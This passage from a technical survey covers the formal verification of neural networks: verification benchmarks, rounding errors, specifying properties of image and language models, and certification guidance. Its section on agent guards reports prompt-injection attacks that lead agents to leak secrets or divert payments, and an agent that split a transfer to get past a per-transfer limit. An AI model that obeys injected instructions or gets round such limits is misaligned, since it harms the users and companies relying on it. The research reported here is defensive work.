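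Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which one of its developers announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, removes the need for merging. A user can declare a second network "equal-to" the first, then write conditions that involve both. For Property 2, the conditions would be d ≤ d′ and v > v′. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation, so the property is proved if no inputs meet all the conditions. Another declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

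Three of the competition's benchmarks are directly relevant to the properties in a partial specification. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which solved every problem in these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (life of aircraft parts) | 3 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
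| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 11 | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |

NN4Sys covers networks that replace parts of ordinary computer systems. Some predict where a record is stored in a database, others estimate how many records a search will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. The properties limit the prediction error, and for the last two tasks they also require monotonicity. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, including the monotonicity properties, which Ladner and colleagues do not count separately. Vibecheck proved 184 and PyRAT 163. The α,β-CROWN team helped create this benchmark, which may have given the tool an advantage.

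Another benchmark, new in 2026, tests monotonicity on 31 ACAS Xu networks. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools found every violation. Nothing in the networks' structure makes them monotone, and it is unclear whether anyone had reason to expect them to be, because the organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 37-million-parameter limit in the table is nearly 3,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, yet every tool can fail on much smaller networks if many inputs vary at once and many ReLUs are undecided. One benchmark deliberately includes image-recognition problems on which α,β-CROWN had previously run out of time. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of those 60 problems, more than any other tool.

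### Predicting the life of aircraft parts

The Collins benchmark came from a project in which Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, developed networks that estimate a part's *remaining useful life*, meaning how much longer it will last. The inputs are sensor readings from a series of moments during flight, 400 to 800 numbers in all. Maintenance crews could use the estimates to replace parts when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule.

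The company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied such a network for mechanical bearings and published their findings in 2023. The benchmark contains three kinds of property.

| Kind | Permitted inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 readings vary by up to 5% to 40% around a recorded case | The estimate changes little |
| Local monotonicity | Readings shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded case | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
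| If-then range | Readings lie within stated ranges | The estimate lies within a stated range |

Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, each proving the property in 45 and finding a violation in 17. Neither Ladner and colleagues nor EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the study, reports which kinds of property failed. The summary concludes that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification, but that the tools must handle larger models before they are widely useful.

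Some of the 17 violations may reveal real weaknesses in the networks. Others may arise because the property is too strict, since a 40% change in 16 readings could be good evidence that a bearing is wearing out. An engineer would have to examine each counterexample to tell which explanation applies. The proofs are also limited. A stability proof that lets 16 readings vary holds the other several hundred fixed, and it covers only cases close to the recorded one.

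Cofer and his colleagues found a more obvious fault when they used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

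### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and may contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute fault that made its counterexamples invalid. The published totals do not separate false alarms like these, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could let a dangerous network into use.

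Some tools are not designed to be sound. SobolBox runs the network on many inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and may report a proof if none of the outputs violates the property. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". None of the 115 proofs it reported on ACAS Xu turned out to be wrong, but a search like this could miss a violation that occurs only in a narrow spike in a network's output.

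The competition catches a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one benchmark of 200 image-recognition problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT won the benchmark. But ACT had given ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The benchmark's creators had also removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect.

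Two benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in places that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer was on SoundnessBench, as were eight of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers. Requiring each verifier to write out its proof would be a stronger safeguard, because a much simpler program could then check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

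**Rounding.** Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of the wrong function. Many treat a network as exact mathematics, but computers usually run it with 32-bit *floating-point* numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Suppose a developer replaces the first term of the speed network, ReLU(d), with

ReLU(d + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, this changes nothing. But around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so at 5 metres the computer rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008, and the network permits 8 m/s instead of 5. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would still report Property 1 as proved.

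Rounding errors in ordinary networks are much smaller, but even a tiny error matters when a property leaves no margin. The speed network reaches the limit of 5 m/s exactly, so any upward rounding would violate Property 1. An engineer can allow for this by training a network to stay below a stricter limit than safety requires, such as 4.9 m/s, and proving that it does.

Some verifiers account for rounding directly. PyRAT's developers say that the bounds it computes remain valid for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the number type. If they choose "real", they accept that the proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing verifiers would otherwise not comply with the standard.

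A full solution is harder because the rounded result also depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what each operation must return. A working group has been preparing one for part of the format since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Exact verification is also harder in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete for finite-precision arithmetic and properties stated bit by bit. Most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

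**Tolerances.** Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Property 1 is true, and it covers distances only up to 10 metres. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and a tool submits 10.0001 metres as a counterexample. The original speed network permits 5.00002 m/s at that distance, so the organisers would have to accept the counterexample, as well as another tool's proof that the property holds.

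The 2026 rules are stricter. The input must meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof was wrong. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, as 4.99995 m/s at 9 metres would, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a competing proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the organisers' own software also rounds.

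**Changed weights.** A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. Those weights can change if radiation or an attack flips bits in memory, and some specialised chips store weights only approximately. A verifier could in principle let every weight vary within a small range, but each weight multiplies a signal that also varies, so the problem no longer consists of linear inequalities. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that this makes verification hard even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to verify.

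## Models that take images or language

The properties checked so far concern inputs with a clear meaning, such as a distance in metres or the angle to another aircraft. A camera provides only brightness and colour values for each pixel. Suppose an engineer wants a camera-based network to permit at most 5 m/s when a pedestrian is within ten metres. The engineer would first have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that.

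### The grounding problem

The two conditions that Salay and Czarnecki wrote for pedestrians run into this difficulty to different degrees. Their necessary condition is that anything the model labels a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. To check it, a program needs the object's outline in the image and its distance from the camera. For a simple camera,

real height = height in pixels × distance / focal length in pixels.

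In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall standing 20 metres away takes up 90 pixels, and the formula gives 90 × 20 / 1,000 = 1.8 metres. If the distance sensor wrongly reports 28 metres, the result is 2.52 metres, and the check rejects a correct detection. With the broken sensor that always reports 100 metres, the result would be 9 metres. The condition is usable, but only as reliable as the outline and the distance it is given.

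Their sufficient condition describes a standing figure by its body parts. In logical form, an image I meets it if

The image shows an object and contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, which are connected.

The last two requirements prevent a program from counting the same leg or arm twice. But the formula defines a concept using four others, such as Leg, and nobody can fully specify any of the five. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*.

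A shop mannequin also satisfies the formula. Salay and Czarnecki suggest adding context, such as a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, but "shop window" needs a definition in pixels too.

Engineers can avoid these definitions by stating the property in terms of something other than the raw image. The promise then depends on how well that substitute matches the real scene.

### Properties over detected objects

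A detector can turn an image into a list of objects with their types and positions. Software can then build a *scene graph*, whose nodes are the objects and whose links are relations such as "in the same lane". *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions* (2020) builds such graphs from driving images. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses graphs to state and monitor spatial properties of automated driving functions.

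Property 1 is easy to write in this form: if the graph contains an object in the car's lane and within ten metres of the car, the permitted speed is at most 5 m/s. A guard can check this for every image with a few lines of code.

This promise covers only objects the detector finds. If it misses a pedestrian, the graph has no node for that person, and the car can satisfy the property while driving towards them. The lane detector discussed earlier had to find only 91% of the real lane markings, so a property over detected markings might leave out the other 9%.

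The 2020 work also tested its method without such errors by building graphs from the exact positions and types of vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car on a real road doesn't have this exact information.

### A second network inside the property

Another option is to let a separate network decide whether the precondition is true. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network f that drives a car from camera images and must slow down at stop signs. They train another network, g, to recognise stop signs, and write the property as

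if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Here g is a *neural predicate*, a condition in a formula that is true or false depending on a network's output. A verifier then searches for an image x for which g outputs yes and f outputs any other command. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the verifier Marabou and tried it on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits.

Users can state such properties in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that every main-track benchmark in the 2026 competition had a version in that format.

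A proof of this property compares f with g, and g can be wrong about the road. The table shows three cases in which f does not slow the car.

| Real stop sign | Output of g | Result of the check | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Violation | Dangerous |
| Yes | No | No violation | Dangerous |
| No | Yes | Violation | Harmless |

The check misses the danger in the middle row, which is most likely when f and g have the same weakness. For example, the training data for both may have lacked snow-covered signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different network structure. They also suggest that regulators or certification companies could supply reference networks.

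A neural predicate can also limit a property to realistic inputs. A verifier that searches all possible images often finds counterexamples that no camera would record. An engineer can add a precondition that a network must recognise the image as realistic, but the proof then doesn't cover any real image that this network wrongly rejects.

### Generating images from physical variables

A *generator* works in the opposite direction, turning a few physical variables into an image. Suppose G(d, b) draws the view from a car with an obstacle d metres ahead at brightness b, and a network F calculates a permitted speed from the image. An engineer can join G and F into one network and state Property 1 as

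for every d from 0 to 10 and every b from 0.2 to 1, F(G(d, b)) ≤ 5.

The joined network has two inputs, whereas a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values. The scaling layer in the wildfire detector check was a very simple generator.

The proof covers only images that G can generate. To extend it to real images, an engineer would need to know that every real image differs by at most ε from the generated image for the same distance and brightness, and that F's output changes by at most L per unit of difference between images. The permitted speed for a real image would then be at most 5 + Lε. A verifier may be able to calculate L, but nobody can measure the difference for every image the camera will take. If G never generates a person in a wheelchair, for instance, the difference could be large for real images that show one.

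Generators can also alter existing images. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a learned generator to add snow to photographs, mainly to produce more training data. The original and snowy photographs can also serve as a two-input test, because the network should detect the same pedestrian in both.

### Testing pairs of inputs

A test of this kind needs only a change to the input and a rule about how the output may respond, not a definition of a pedestrian or even the correct answer for each image. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents a language for writing such rules. A *k-safety property* compares k runs of a model. Monotonicity compares two runs, so it is a 2-safety property.

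One of their properties concerns a model that judges whether a hotel review is positive. Each review has a section for praise and one for complaints. The test takes four steps:

1. Pick two reviews at random.
2. Make a new review by adding the second review's complaints to the first review.
3. Run the model on the first review and on the new one.
4. Report a violation if the model rates the new review as more positive.

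The team ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table gives the average number of distinct violations for four of the models, added up over each model's properties.

| Model | Example of a property | Properties violated | Tests | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | If the model reads a blurred digit correctly, it also reads the sharp one correctly | 1 of 1 | 5,000 | 22 |
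| Spoken commands | The same, with added noise instead of blur | 1 of 1 | 5,000 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | More complaints never make a review more positive | 4 of 4 | 20,000 | 3,288 |
| Simulated moon lander | Lowering the ground, which gives more time to land, never causes more crashes | 2 of 2 | 10,000 | 3,459 |

The tested models, including ones for credit and criminal risk, violated 24 of the 30 properties. Four of the other six held only because the models almost ignored the inputs involved.

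The violations were also useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten moon landers in the usual way and ten that sometimes started from situations where a test had failed. The best version from the new method had fewer violations in eight of the ten comparisons and the same number in the other two.

Passing every test does not prove that a property always holds. If 5,000 independent tests find no violation, the true violation rate is below about 0.06% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to inputs drawn and altered in the same way as the test inputs. It does not cover an attacker who searches for rare failures, or real blur that differs from the simulated blur.

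### What can be stated exactly about language

For a language model, the easiest property to guarantee is the form of the output. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of possible next tokens. Before each choice, a program can remove every token that would break a given grammar, which makes the grammar a hard constraint.

For example, a grammar could require a driving assistant to answer with the word "speed" followed by a whole number from 0 to 5. The answer would then always satisfy Property 1, but the grammar would also limit the car to 5 m/s on an empty road. To apply the limit only near obstacles, the program would have to choose the grammar according to the measured distance.

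| Requirement | What can check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The output follows a grammar | A parser | Whether the content is true |
| Code uses data types correctly | A type checker | Whether the code does the right thing |
| Code satisfies a stated theorem | A proof checker | Whether the theorem covers everything that matters |
| An agent uses only permitted tools, with permitted arguments | A guard that examines each call | Whether the call is what the user needs |
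| The output is harmless or honest | No exact test | |

Code can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless, like the network that always outputs 0. Suppose a model writes a sorting program and proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input also meets this specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

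The term "harmless" has its own grounding problem. A developer can train a classifier to recognise harmful text and use it as a neural predicate, but the promise then covers only what the classifier recognises as harmful. For actions, even a perfect reading of the text is not enough. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues the command delete_user(7731). The text contains nothing harmful, but whether the deletion is acceptable depends on whether the user authorised it and whether the instruction came from the user or from a document the agent had read.

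### Rules for agents

An *agent* is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by cancelling a booking or sending a payment. Developers usually put the company's rules in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. A guard between the model and its tools can enforce the rules by checking every tool call before it takes effect. The guard reads facts such as who owns an order from the company's database, so it will not allow a call just because the model's output states that a customer has agreed.

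*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate a written policy into such rules. One draft rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the two tools that identify customers. A program without any language model checks the drafts and repairs or rejects those with structural faults. Of the drafts, 37% had such faults for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never function.

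Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also record which earlier events could have influenced each action. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They prove that, for every possible history of events, their guard admits a call only if the formal policy allows it.

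All three teams used *τ²-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. AgentDojo and DTap test agents against attackers, who may hide instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. For these two, the table gives task success without an attack.

| Study | Test | Violations or successful attacks, without guard | With guard | Task success, without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
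| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | 66.3% of calls that change data | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench, retail | 30.8% of calls that change data | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5% of attacks | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo | 14.1% of attacks | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues | τ²-bench | At least 33 calls | 0 calls | 72.7% | 70.9% |
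| Sankar and colleagues | DTap, direct attacks | 57.9% of attacks | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the teams used different models and rules. The airline figure also depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the guard falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

A guard can raise task success when a violation would ruin the task. An agent that wrongly cancels a flight cannot undo the mistake, but if a guard blocks the cancellation, the agent can try something else. Palumbo and colleagues found that with a guard, the average success of three leading models on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Yu and colleagues report in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that a much simpler guard, made of four hand-written checks, raised the success of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from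 29.6% to 42.0% on airline tasks.

A guard can block a lot of legitimate work when that work looks like an attack. In the banking test, the guard allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. In one of the other AgentDojo areas, Yu and colleagues' guard reduced success on ordinary tasks by 76 percentage points.

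The large loss on DTap occurred because Sankar and colleagues gave the agent permission to read data but not to change it, so tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, task success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Explaining why the guard blocked a call may also help the agent. Task success on τ²-bench was 70.9% when the refusal included the broken rule and a suggested remedy, and 68.9% with a bare refusal, although a difference this small could be chance.

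Some developers use another language model as the guard. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models. The guard stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Part of the problem was that after three rejected attempts, the system let the last one through.

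Even a proved guard depends on conditions outside the proof. Palumbo and colleagues note that every relevant action must pass through the guard and that the facts it receives must be accurate. The written rules must also match the intended policy. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the banking guard let agents divert a payment to someone the user had paid before, because its written rules allowed it.

A guard on tool calls does not cover what the agent writes to the user. In Sankar and colleagues' tests in customer service and travel, attacks meant to produce a harmful reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it.

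### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A rule about individual tool calls can hold for every call even when the calls together defeat its purpose. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an experiment in which a bank allowed at most $1,000 per transfer. When the user asked for a $2,000 transfer, the agent made two transfers of $1,000. Each transfer satisfied the property "the amount is at most $1,000", but together they violated the bank's policy against splitting a payment.

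The guard can catch this if the property covers the history as well. For example, it could require that

the amount of this transfer + all earlier transfers today ≤ $1,000.

The first transfer passes and the second fails, because the total would be $2,000. But the new rule also blocks a customer with two unrelated $600 bills to pay.

Totals are not enough when the danger lies in a combination of different actions. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then sends an email to someone outside the company. Each step may be part of normal work. If the supplier's document contains hidden instructions to send out secrets, the sequence is a data theft. Palumbo and colleagues' guard handles this in three steps:

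1. It marks the supplier's document as untrusted and the confidential file as secret.
2. It passes these marks on to every later event that could depend on either document.
3. It blocks any email to an outsider that carries both marks.

The guard treats everything a model writes as if it could depend on everything the model has read in the conversation. Once the agent has read both documents, the guard therefore blocks even a harmless email to an outsider, which may partly explain why the agent completes fewer tasks with the guard in place.

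*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if a guard records the types of action in a session and blocks every listed combination, no permitted sequence can contain one of them. The agent therefore cannot cause a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the list includes at least one combination that the outcome requires. With several agents, a separate record for each may miss a listed combination, because *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither could reach it alone.

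Dangerous combinations can also consist of ordinary actions. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, a sequence of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21.0% of runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks in which an agent can recognize the danger only by combining facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei. According to her record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session's page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. The agent has permission to open both pages, fill in the form and confirm the booking, so a guard that checks only permissions would allow every step.

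Like the tests on hotel reviews, SEAM compares pairs of cases. Each task has a harmless version with one fact changed, such as a tub at 32 °C, and another version in which the user states the danger outright. Most of the general-purpose models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of the five settings tested they completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions.

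The models that made the harmful bookings had usually received the relevant facts. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the booking.

A programmer could prevent the spa booking with the simple property that the water temperature must not exceed the client's limit. But the guard would need both numbers as database fields, and in this task one of them is in a note about the client's health. SEAM contains 150 different hazards in 49 kinds of business, and someone would have to think of each one before writing a rule against it.

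## From a proved property to a safety claim

A verifier can prove that the speed network satisfies Properties 1 and 2 at every distance from 0 to 100 metres. But a safety case needs a different kind of statement, such as "the car stops before it hits an obstacle", and that statement is false for this network.

### Two true properties and a collision

Suppose the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At a speed of v, it covers v metres during the reaction. Braking to a halt takes a further v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the stopping distance is

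v + v²/10.

The car stops in time if this is at most d. If it is travelling at the permitted speed towards a stationary obstacle, there are three cases:

1. From 0 to 5 metres, v = d. The stopping distance is d + d²/10, which is more than d at every distance above 0.
2. From 5 to 10 metres, v = 5. The stopping distance is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 metres, so the car stops in time only from 7.5 metres on.
3. From 10 to 100 metres, v = 3 + 0.2d. The stopping distance is 3.9 + 0.32d + 0.004d², which is less than d throughout this range.

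The network therefore permits a speed that is too high at every distance above 0 and below 7.5 metres.

| d (m) | Permitted speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Highest safe speed (m/s) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.66 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 2.24 |
| 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.18 | None |
| 100 | 23 | 75.9 | 27.02 | None |

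Both proofs are correct. Property 1 reflects a decision that impacts above 5 m/s were unacceptable, and no impact in the table exceeds that speed. But Property 1 sets one limit for the whole ten metres, while the hazard depends on both speed and distance, so the limit is too loose at 5 metres and stricter than necessary at 10. Property 2 doesn't help, because speed can rise steadily with distance and still be too high everywhere.

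The missing property is

**Property 3:** for every d from 0 to 100, v + v²/10 is at most d.

Solving for v gives v ≤ √(25 + 10d) − 5. Verifiers usually take linear conditions, and this one is curved. The curve bends downwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies below it. Between 0 and 20 metres, the line through its endpoints is v = d/2, so an engineer can prove v ≤ d/2 there instead. This condition is slightly too strict, since it rejects 5 m/s at 8 metres, where the car could just stop in time.

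A smaller network satisfies all three properties:

v(d) = 0.5 ReLU(d) − 0.3 ReLU(d − 10)

It permits half the distance up to ten metres and the original speeds beyond that. A team could have discovered the need for it by simulating one emergency stop from five metres. More work on the first two proofs would not have revealed that need, because a verifier checks only the properties that someone has written down.

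### Five links between the proof and the road

Property 3 is still a statement about a formula. To conclude from it that the car won't hit anything, a team has to rely on five links in the argument, and each can fail even for the corrected network.

1. **The property captures the hazard.** Properties 1 and 2 failed here.
2. **The input lies in the precondition.** The proof stops at 100 metres. If the manufacturer fits a longer-range sensor and it reports 200 metres, the network permits 43 m/s, from which the car needs 228 metres to stop.
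3. **The sensor reports the truth.** With an obstacle 8 metres away, the broken sensor reports 100 metres, and the network permits 23 m/s.
4. **The deployed code is the verified model.** Suppose an engineer rounds every weight to the nearest quarter to fit a small chip. The 0.3 becomes 0.25, the permitted speed at 100 metres rises to 27.5 m/s, and stopping takes 103 metres.
5. **The rest of the system behaves as assumed.** On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance is v + v²/5. The car still stops in time from up to 60 metres, but from 100 metres it needs 129.

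Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. A guard can replace any reading above 100 metres with 100, which keeps the input in the domain. If the sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre, the engineer can prove that v + v²/10 is at most d − 0.5 for readings from 1.1 to 100 metres, and a guard can set the speed to 0 for shorter readings. The half-metre margin does not protect against larger sensor errors, such as one of 92 metres.

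The simplest remedy for the fourth link is to verify the rounded network. This is harder in an aircraft, where the trained model passes through several conversions before it runs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers train on powerful computers with tools that may be unsuitable for flight, then run the model on limited hardware. According to their account of a draft standard, engineers can confirm that the two versions match only after integrating the software and hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what such a conversion must preserve. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) takes a tool normally used for adversarial training or verification and uses it to calculate the range of values in each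 intermediate layer, then compares these ranges with stated limits.

If an accident requires at least one broken link, the probability of an accident is no greater than the sum of the links' failure probabilities. Suppose the sensor gives a false reading in 1 of 100,000 encounters and the road is more slippery than assumed in 1 of 1,000. The sum is about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the road. A proof removes the network's contribution to the sum, but even a better proof cannot reduce the contributions of the sensor and the road.

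### Where proof ends and statistics begin

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that the realistic goal for most learned components is a statistical guarantee. They start from a correct function f and an *operational profile* O, which gives the probability of each input in use. The failure probability of a network N is then

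the sum of O(x) over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

This is the same quantity that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, calls the probability of failure on a random demand.

The violation rate depends on both the network and the profile. The version of the speed network with the spike violates Property 1 between 6 and 8 metres. If 0.1% of a motorway car's readings fall in that range, its violation rate is 0.1%. A parking robot with the same weights and 20% of its readings in that range would have a violation rate of 20%, which is 200 times as high.

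Bensalem and colleagues split the failure probability into three parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best possible network of the same design, which better training can reduce. The second is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier of any kind, which a better design can reduce. The third is error that no classifier could avoid, for example because two people label the same image differently, and only better data can reduce it.

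Assessors can argue that a conventional program may be perfect, because engineers can check its code against a specification. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument will ever work for a learned model of a real-world task, because failures are too easy to find. They also note that formal verification is limited either by the number of neurons or by how many inputs may vary at once. They therefore propose analysing both the learned component and the whole system, the latter usually in simulation, and then calculating what the component's statistical guarantee implies for the system. Data recorded in use can then help to estimate the chance that the system will run for the next hour without a failure.

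A proof can reduce the number of tests needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a verifier proves a property for a region that contains 90% of the inputs met in use. The team then needs tests only from the other 10%. If 3,000 independent tests there find no violation, the violation rate in that part is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the overall rate is below 0.01%. Without the proof, the same result would take about 30,000 tests. But the 90% is an estimate, and it changes if the system moves to a different road.

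Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the lowest failure rates some applications require. The lane-keeping function that Shahbeigi and colleagues studied had a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of driving. Teams have to combine evidence about separate parts instead. The usual calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. If each of two detectors independently misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both miss 1 in a million. Suppose instead that each detector misses people only in fog, which occurs 1% of the time, and then independently misses 1 in 10. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss 1 in 10,000.

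The practical advantage of a statistical approach is that a regulator can run tests without full access to a model's structure and weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that exact verification requires that access.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The most detailed public guidance is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The agency intended it as the basis for later rules, but it is not binding. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and excludes models that continue to learn in operation.

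Several of its objectives correspond to links in the chain above:

| Link | What the concept paper asks of the applicant |
|---|---|
| Property and hazard | Record the safety requirements for the learned component, and have experts review whether the stated operating domain is correct and complete |
| Input and precondition | Monitor whether the system is inside its operating domain, and detect inputs unlike the training data |
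| Model and property | Perform "requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" |
| Code and model | Show that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's stated properties |
| Component and system | Test the component on its target hardware, connected to the real sensors |

The paper recommends tests for the third row, and an analysis showing that the tests cover every requirement. The objective does not require a formal specification, although Christensen and colleagues describe EASA as requiring verification against one. A requirement such as "correct in 95% of frames" would be enough.

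EASA's concept paper calls formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions but adds that "those methods appear to be limited to local evaluations". That is too pessimistic for small networks, since verifiers had already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over wide ranges of inputs. The agency's 2023 study with Collins on aircraft bearings had been more positive about using formal methods to check intended behaviour. The concept paper goes further on the conversion to flight hardware, saying that specific verification methods, such as formal ones, are likely to be necessary.

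The paper also asks for a limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error measured in development and the error in operation. One classical bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√[(h · ln(2n/h) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and h measures how flexible the type of model is. With h = 13,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 26 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and allows applicants to use a separate test set. About 15,000 independent test cases are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most 1 point above the measured one. That error rate is an average over the operating domain, so a low value does not rule out a spike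 at seven metres.

Covering the domain is a separate problem. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give ten billion boxes. The concept paper's method for confirming that performance tests are complete requires covering all pairs of parameters, which gives only 4,500 combinations. But these tests could miss a failure that requires fog, low sun and a wet runway together.

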